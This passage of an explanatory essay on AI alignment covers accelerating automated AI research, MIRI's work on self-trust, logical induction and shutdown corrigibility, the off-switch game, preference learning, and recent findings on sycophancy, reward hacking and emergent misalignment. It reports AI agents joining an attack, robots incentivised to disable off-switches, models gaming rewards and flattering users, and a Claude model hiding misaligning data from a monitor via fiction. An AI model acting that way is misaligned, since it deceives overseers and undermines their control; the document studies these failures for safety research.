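One doubling isn't enough to support that conclusion, because an explosion requires AI's help to grow faster than the research gets harder, and a single measurement can't show whether it will. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so Walsh's argument about diminishing returns is less reassuring than it was. The acceleration also surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

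Anthropic's monitoring already offers some evidence on whether people can keep up. IT之家 reports that the company's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, and that people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Other AI systems do the rest of the checking. This may work well while those systems are reliable, but if they share the agents' faults, people will see very few of the mistakes. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

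### Machines unlike those of 2014

The evidence is now strong for two of the four premises, harmful side goals and badly specified tasks, and good for a third, that AI speeds up its own development. The fourth, the orthogonality thesis, is harder to test. Current models can apply great ability to a worthless aim such as cheating on a test, but Goertzel doubted the thesis for machines much more intelligent than people, and none are available to study.

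Today's systems also differ from the paperclip machine in ways Bostrom's argument didn't anticipate. Training gives them a mixture of habits that varies with the situation, rather than a goal written as a formula. This is why one agent refused to join an attack that hundreds of others joined. It makes a relentless maximiser less likely, but it also prevents developers from reading a model's goals and checking them for mistakes.

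Another of Bostrom's examples was a machine that turned the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reported that Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and nothing like this happened. This is mildly reassuring, although the model had neither the power nor the need to take over the solar system.

Bostrom mostly discussed a single machine that pulls ahead of everyone else. The agents of 2026 were individually limited, and became dangerous by dividing up the work and sharing what they learned. Unlike the hypothetical paperclip machine, they left much of their reasoning in text that people could still read, so investigators could find out afterwards why they had acted.

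The warnings also came earlier than many people had feared. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago he and other sceptical computer scientists expected clear signs before any AI takeover, such as agents escaping and conspiring to hack websites, and machines solving the most famous problems in mathematics. He now says both have happened and that Yudkowsky was right about the importance of the problem. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

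People were still able to stop it, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. Nobody has yet seen how a machine behaves when its overseers can't switch it off, which is the case that worried Bostrom most.

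## Designing agents that can be proved reliable

MIRI responded to these dangers by looking for a theory of reliable agents before anyone built a powerful one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the research agenda behind most of MIRI's work until 2017. They thought testing alone could never justify enough confidence in a machine cleverer than its testers, because it might find plans that none of them had imagined. The designers would also need to know exactly what problem the machine was solving and why its methods should solve it.

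The researchers picked problems that few other people were studying, that mathematicians could start on at once, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. For example, people can't trust a machine's advice on preventing deception if it already has a reason to deceive them. Some of the problems came from AIXI's limits, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, or how it can keep pursuing the goal of making diamond after its picture of physics changes.

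### Trusting a successor

An AI that improves itself has to decide whether to hand control to a new version. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) wanted it to base that decision on something like mathematical proof. If every rewrite carries an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, an AI that rewrites itself 1,000 times has about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Proofs from true axioms don't accumulate risk in this way.

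The old version, or parent, can't work out in advance everything the new version, or child, will do, because then the child would be no cleverer. The parent has to reason about the child in general terms. Suppose both act only after proving that the action is safe, using a set of axioms and rules called T. The parent would like to argue that the child acts only on T's proofs and that T's proofs are right, so whatever the child does is safe.

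A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the second step. It says that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T can prove P itself. To see why this is a problem, let P be "this rewrite is safe", and suppose that T contains the assumption that any proof of P in T is right. Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P". The following argument can then be carried out inside T:

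1. Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it has proved L. According to L, P follows from that, so T proves P.
2. By assumption, proofs of P are right, so P is true. Therefore, if T proves L, then P.
3. This is exactly what L means, so T has now proved L.
4. By step 2, P is true.

The argument doesn't depend on what the rewrite does, so it would work just as well for a disastrous one. If T included a general assumption that whatever it proves is true, it could prove any statement. The parent can therefore accept the child's proofs only where it could have proved the same thing itself, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer child. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

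One way around the problem is to give the child a weaker set of axioms. A parent can consistently assume that a weaker system's proofs are right, but each generation then has weaker axioms than the last. If the first machine has ten extra layers of such assumptions, it can approve a chain of at most ten successors.

Schemes that let the trust continue forever ran into a different problem, which *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button.

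MIRI's researchers found partial solutions to both problems. In one of them, parametric polymorphism, if the child proves that its actions are safe for the next *n* steps, the parent believes this for only *n* − 1 steps. That is enough, because the parent's own action takes up the remaining step. The value of *n* stays unspecified, so the chain has no fixed end. *Vingean Reflection*, a later review of open problems, says that this method avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but that researchers didn't regard it as the final answer. The method also applied only to agents that reason by proof, while any realistic agent would have to act on probabilities.

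### Probabilities for mathematics

Ordinary probability theory can't describe uncertainty about mathematics. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. But a real machine has to make decisions before it has finished calculating, for example when it predicts what a long program will do.

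Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found a way to assign such probabilities and improve them over time. They imagined a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. A slow theorem prover publishes new proofs every day.

They consider prices good if no trader with a fast strategy can exploit the market. A strategy counts as fast if the time it needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. Exploiting the market means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

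Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem prover has published the proof, every new share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so these prices fail the test. Prices can also fail when nobody ever proves the statements involved. Suppose a trader spends $5 on 10 shares in one statement at 20 cents each and 10 in another at 30 cents each. If the theorem prover then shows that at least one of the two is true, without showing which, the shares are worth at least $10.

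The same standard applies to the digits of π. If they are hard to predict, a fast trader can do no better than expect about a tenth of them to be 7s. Traders can also sell shares to the market at its own prices, so a market that kept "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents would lose about 5 cents on each share it bought. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer can produce prices that meet this standard. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing list of possible traders into one, limiting how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no money, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders must change their orders gradually as prices change.

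This also resolves some paradoxes, such as the one posed by a statement that means "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy it, but if the price is 60 cents, it is false and everyone should sell. In the long run, the algorithm's price settles so close to 50 cents that fast traders can't tell which side it will fall on.

The algorithm also learns to trust its own future beliefs. On the assumption that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, it assigns the statement at least 95% now, apart from an error that shrinks over time. This is a weaker form of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out, and it was the most promising link between this work and the problem of successors. But it concerns beliefs, and doesn't tell an agent which successor to build.

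Garrabrant and colleagues called their method "ultimately impractical". They gave no overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm considers the traders. They also proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to get close to $1. If one could, people could use the prices to decide whether any statement is provable, which is known to be impossible. The guarantees therefore hold only in the long run, so anyone who needs an answer by a deadline can't rely on them.

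### Choices that others can predict

Software is easier to predict than people are, because others can read its code or run a copy. In a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem, a company reads an agent's program and predicts whether it will take both boxes on offer or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the company predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The company fills the boxes before the agent chooses, and its predictions are right 99% of the time.

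An agent that considers only what its action will cause takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in them and together they always hold $1,000 more than the second box alone. But the company can see from the agent's program that it reasons this way, so the second box is usually empty. The agent gets $11,000 on average (1% of $1 million, plus $1,000), whereas an agent that takes only the second box averages $990,000.

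Some philosophers still think that taking both boxes is rational, and that the company rewards irrational agents. MIRI's researchers thought an agent should treat its choice as the output of a calculation that the company has also performed. If the calculation had given a different result, the company's prediction would have been different too.

It is hard to say exactly what "had come out differently" means. A fixed program in a fixed situation produces only one output, so any other output is logically impossible, and it isn't obvious what would follow from it. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should count as the same calculation, and nobody had a general answer. The other party might, for example, have rewritten the program in another language, or have a version that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

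Researchers made progress on a special case, in which two programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Each can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate, and Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists. The same theorem that prevents an agent from trusting its successor helps these programs cooperate, and a program that always betrays cannot exploit either of them.

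### An agent that doesn't mind being switched off

Even a carefully designed agent might have the wrong goal, so MIRI also studied how to keep it open to correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
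- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

They wanted an agent with no incentive to mislead people, and they rejected adding penalties for deception to its goal. An agent that still gains by misleading people will look for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

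As a test case, they studied a shutdown button. An agent has a normal goal, such as making paperclips, and a second goal, to shut down safely, which replaces the first if people press the button. Suppose the agent expects to score 100 by working, and that there is an even chance that people will press the button. It can block the button or press the button itself, and either costs it 5 points. Its expected score depends on how many points the second goal gives for shutting down:

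| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | **95** | 5 |
| 500 | 300 | 95 | **495** |
| Always equal to what it would have scored by working | **100** | 95 | 95 |

With too few points for shutting down, the agent resists. With too many, it tries to get itself switched off, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something alarming so that people will press it. The last row is utility indifference, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. In the version that Soares and his co-authors analysed, the agent's score is:

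$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

Here $U_N$ is the score for the normal goal, $U_S$ is the score for shutting down, and $E$ is the expected value given the agent's first action. The correction $f$ adds the score the agent would have gotten from working and subtracts the score it would get from shutting down. If the expected score is 100 for working and 10 for shutting down, $f$ is 90.

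This agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. But the proposal has two serious faults.

The agent has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and the extra work of making the machines obey the button would lower its score by 1 point. If it skips this work, the machines will keep running after a shutdown, which $U_S$ scores at −1,000. But $f$ then rises to 1,100, so the agent still expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button. If it does the work, it expects 99, so it leaves the machines unable to respond to the button.

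The correction also gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent the same score after tails, so it builds the arm. A more powerful agent might commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that people would switch it off.

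Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open". They didn't expect anyone to put this button on a real machine, but they thought failing to solve such a simple version was a bad sign.

Philosophers have since considered giving an agent shutdown as its main goal. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues that if such an agent escaped human control, it would just press its own shutdown button. It might also manipulate people into switching it off, as the 2015 paper had warned, though Goldstein thinks this danger is not so serious. That may be true if the agent can reach its button, but an agent that can't would have a reason to frighten people into switching it off.

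### Would any of this apply to real AI?

Many people who took the risks seriously doubted that this was the right research. In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky told MIRI's staff that he often talked to two machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, about how bad its strategy was (transcript in MIRI, 2013). A reader of the draft on self-modifying agents wrote that there might be 10 billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one would almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model, even a wrong one, lets researchers state exactly what it can't do, and that they had to start somewhere.

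In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy had asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to review recent papers. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, there was a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

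Soares (2016) answered the reviewers one by one in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. Several reviewers thought that real systems would use rules of thumb and would never run into Löb's theorem, much as people manage to trust themselves without proving anything. Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but said MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for describing what programs do. He also argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

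That argument isn't decisive, because a rule of thumb can be reliable in ordinary cases even if the ideal version fails in strange ones. Soares described the real disagreement more accurately when he guessed that MIRI expected alignment to be much harder without a principled understanding of how a system reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first.

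The alternative was to study the learning systems that already existed. In June 2016 Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The great advantage of such problems is that researchers can find out by experiment that they are wrong. MIRI saw some merit in this approach and started a second agenda, on machine learning, that year. MIRI (2016) said that the grant would support both agendas.

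Logical induction improved MIRI's standing with funders. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed the result very favourably. Open Philanthropy gave another $2,652,500 in 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

### MIRI changes course

In 2017 MIRI began new lines of research that involved much more programming, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported slower progress than it had hoped for and said it was moving away from this research. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018) brought the older problems together in an illustrated introduction to the difficulties an agent faces when it is part of its own environment.

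By January 2024 MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They put policy and public communication ahead of research, and the agent foundations team left that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. MIRI now argues for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

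The advisers' doubts about relevance have held up well. Deep learning produced today's general-purpose systems within ten years, and nobody builds or checks them with logical induction. Methods that came from experiments on learning systems, such as training on human ratings, had far more influence. But Soares feared that people would build powerful systems without understanding them, and they did. This supports his view of the problem, though it isn't evidence that MIRI's mathematics would have solved it.

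### Who continues the theory

Most of this work now happens outside MIRI. Wyeth and Hutter use the reflective oracles that MIRI's researchers invented, as does the Google group that studies agents predicting themselves. Demski is again studying when an agent should trust its successor. Vanessa Kosoy, formerly a research associate at MIRI, is developing a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, because no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains it.

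Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of every sufficiently expressive AGI while never making a mistake, always reaching a verdict and running in a reasonable time. Designers could still build one particular system together with a proof about it, or use an inspector that rejects anything it can't verify.

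*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes something like the second option, in which a program may change itself only with a proof that the change preserves some chosen property. In 2016, Soares reported that an attempt to build similar self-checking into a theorem prover was "slow going". This is more practical now because language models can write very long proofs that a computer can check. But someone still has to state the property in a form that a computer could prove. That is feasible for "this program never deletes the backup", but nobody can yet do it for "this neural network will do what people want".

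## Teaching machines what people want

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a goal that designers specify by hand will probably leave something out. Value learning is meant to avoid this by having the machine infer what people want from evidence. In the mid-2010s researchers mainly used evidence of how people behave and which of two results they prefer. Comparisons proved easier to use, and they became a standard part of training language models.

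### Inferring goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply the reward and the program finds behaviour that earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, the program observes someone, assumes that she is acting well by her own standards, and looks for a reward that would explain what she does. If a woman walks ten minutes out of her way to a bakery every morning, the program might infer that she values fresh bread more than ten minutes of her time.

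But the same walk fits many other goals. She might want the exercise or dislike the main road. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because no other route would be better. More observations can narrow the possibilities, such as seeing her take the short route when the bakery is shut, but they never rule out the zero reward. Researchers therefore added rules for choosing among the candidates, such as picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

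People's mistakes make it harder to infer what they want from what they do. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be succeeding. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle such cases, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one. One such explanation is that the person never makes mistakes and always wants to do exactly what she does. A program therefore needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, and it can't learn these from behaviour alone. If the chess player groans, an observer will take this as regret, but only because he already assumes that people groan at things they didn't want.

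### A game in which the person teaches

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley pointed out two other faults. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the goal it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal the person's reward. The second is that a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. She would do better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it practise.

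"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game for two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is, so both players benefit if she teaches the robot and it learns from her.

In one of their examples, the two make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48:

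| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. But a robot that sees her do this will conclude that she prefers paperclips and make nothing else. By making one of each item instead, she gives up 0.04 and gains 3.20. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but in this game she does better by taking the robot's learning into account.

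Solving such games took a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially and removed the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational. The theory still assumes a single human who knows exactly what she wants, but real people often don't know what they want, and they disagree with each other.

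### The off-switch game

The Berkeley group also applied this approach to corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that lets people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a game in which a robot has a plan but isn't sure what the plan is worth to a person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the person and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

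Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, even though it gets no reward for obedience. This gives it a positive reason to keep the switch, whereas MIRI's utility indifference only removed the agent's reasons to interfere with its button.

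Now suppose the odds are 0.95 and 0.05, and the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Waiting yields 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20, or 8.45. Acting at once yields 8.5, so the robot no longer waits. The table adds the two cases in between:

| Chance that the plan is good | Person's errors | Act | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 60% | 1 in 10 | −2 | 0 | **4.6** |
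| 95% | none | 8.5 | 0 | **9.5** |
| 95% | 1 in 10 | **8.5** | 0 | 8.45 |

In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

where $U$ is what the plan is worth, $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows it, and $E$ is the average over the robot's beliefs. In the table, $\Delta$ falls from 6 to −0.05. With these payoffs and this error rate, it becomes negative once the robot is more than about 94.7% sure of its plan.

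So an agent can have a reason to accept being switched off, but only while it is unsure what people want and expects them to judge well. Sometimes it should ignore them. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, to use an example from Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In the last row, acting at once even serves the person slightly better if the robot's estimates are accurate.

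The danger is that the estimates are wrong. If designers give the robot a mistaken list of possible human goals, it may become sure of the wrong goal, and it will then treat an attempt to stop it as a human error. Ryan Carey constructed examples of this in 2018. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, so keeping it permanently unsure isn't a good solution. They also assumed that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the person's decision. If it has other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

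Later work confirmed that the result is fragile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot that can see things the person can't. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the robot may then do better by acting without asking, because she would decide with less information. This limit is serious because a machine much more capable than people would usually know more than they do.

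### Five problems with a cleaning robot

Nobody could put these ideal players into a deep learning system as they stood. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, chose five problems that researchers could already experiment on, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
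- Avoiding reward hacking: if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision or cover the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: what it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

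The obvious solutions to these problems don't work. A designer can't list everything the robot might damage. If she instead penalises every change to the room, the robot will try to stop people from changing anything. She could compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real accidents and failures. The categories fitted, but they left out much of what mattered, such as how organisations had used the systems and who was responsible for them. The criticism is fair, because the original list sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong.

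### Learning from comparisons

The third problem, limited human attention, led to the most influential method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. They came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Amodei and Shane Legg. Their method repeats four steps:

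1. The agent acts, and the program picks pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't tell.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward.

The reward model gives a score $\hat{r}$ to each moment of a clip. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends on the clips' total scores:

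$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}_A}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}_A} + e^{\sum \hat{r}_B}}$$

If A totals 2 and B totals 1, the chance that the person picks A is 0.73. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The researchers also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance from 0.73 to 0.71.

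The method needed very little human effort:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Good on some, but never passed the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflip | 900 | Reliable backflips after less than an hour of human time |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
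| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 | Mostly successful |

People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking a car, while the score counted only cars the agent had passed.

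But an agent trained this way pursues what the reward model predicts, which isn't always what people want. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because people could correct new habits as they appeared. They can't do this when a habit fools them. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

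### From backflips to language models

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a language model in 2019. Raters picked the best of four answers to a prompt, so the formula compared four scores instead of two. InstructGPT followed in 2022 and made the method standard for chatbots.

A language model can find strange text that the reward model scores highly and people would hate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

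$$\text{score} = \hat{r}(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives that answer, $\pi$ is the probability that the new model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46.

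Ziegler's team learned by accident how closely training follows the reward. A coding error reversed the reward's sign, and the model trained while the researchers were asleep. They had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so with the sign reversed, the model learned to write sexually explicit text.

Even with the right sign, the reward model only approximates what people want. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of this by using one large reward model to stand in for people and training smaller ones to imitate it. As training against a small model continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The drift penalty slows this down but doesn't remove the cause.

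Some faults come from the raters. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that agreeing with a user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it praised almost anything users said. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

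Raters also can't reward good work they can't recognise. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to difficult reading questions and programming problems. Training on human approval made the model more convincing but no more accurate. After this training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. As with the robot hand, training had rewarded the appearance of success, but this failure would be much harder to notice.

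### Written principles and help for the raters

Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in December 2022, replaces some human ratings with written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, rewrites it, and then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices train the reward model. People still rated answers for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness.

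Anyone can read the principles and argue with them, whereas thousands of separate ratings don't add up to a clear policy. But the model has to interpret the principles, so its misunderstandings can enter the reward. In 2024 OpenAI began training some models to reason about the text of its safety rules before answering. This gives a model a better chance of applying a rule to an unusual case, but a model can know a rule and still not follow it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

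Other researchers try to help people judge work that is hard to evaluate. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried it in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The result is encouraging, but the debaters could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine, and many important questions have no such passages.

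Developers now make heavy use of automatic checks to reward models for mathematics and programming. These rewards avoid the raters' weaknesses but bring back reward hacking, because a model can learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the task. One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to ask for the cheating during training. In an example Anthropic describes, a model was trained on demonstrations of cheating on software tests, with prompts that requested the cheating, and it didn't learn to cheat in general. This is plausibly because the model learns to cheat when someone asks, which is much less harmful than learning that cheating is normal.

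### How well the methods work in 2026

Current chatbots are mostly helpful and do what people ask, which Owain Evans, who studies how training changes models, counts as a success for existing methods. But he doesn't think those methods are reliable enough for AGI. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him gives an example of a failure that someone who asked only once wouldn't notice. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI.

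In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues in Evans's group trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on incorrect medical advice or examples of reward hacking can have the same effect.

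Reported rates depend heavily on the data, the model and the training method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore compares each model with one that had similar but harmless training, to separate real changes in behaviour from a general loss of ability. The effect is well established, since researchers have produced it in models of many families and sizes. The effect matters because developers can't predict what a model will learn just by deciding what each example should teach.

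Developers screen training data for harmful content, but this may not be enough. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a monitor like those that Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Data can therefore look harmless to a monitor and still teach a model to misbehave. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's products have learned from such data, because the experiment favoured the attacker and Anthropic has other defences.

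It would be safer to know how data will affect a model before training on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict this effect from the data, the model and the situations in which people will test the model. Editing real training data according to the forecasts often improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but did not clearly improve their behaviour. Research on fixing known faults has gone better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced them significantly while largely preserving general ability. The researchers chose failures that public tests can measure, which leaves out failures that fool the people or programs measuring them.

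Because training is unreliable, developers also plan for it to fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model to have good aims, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. The second is to monitor the model and limit what it can access, in case it is hostile. The co-authors include Anca Dragan, who worked on the off-switch game, and Legg. The team hopes to combine such measures into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

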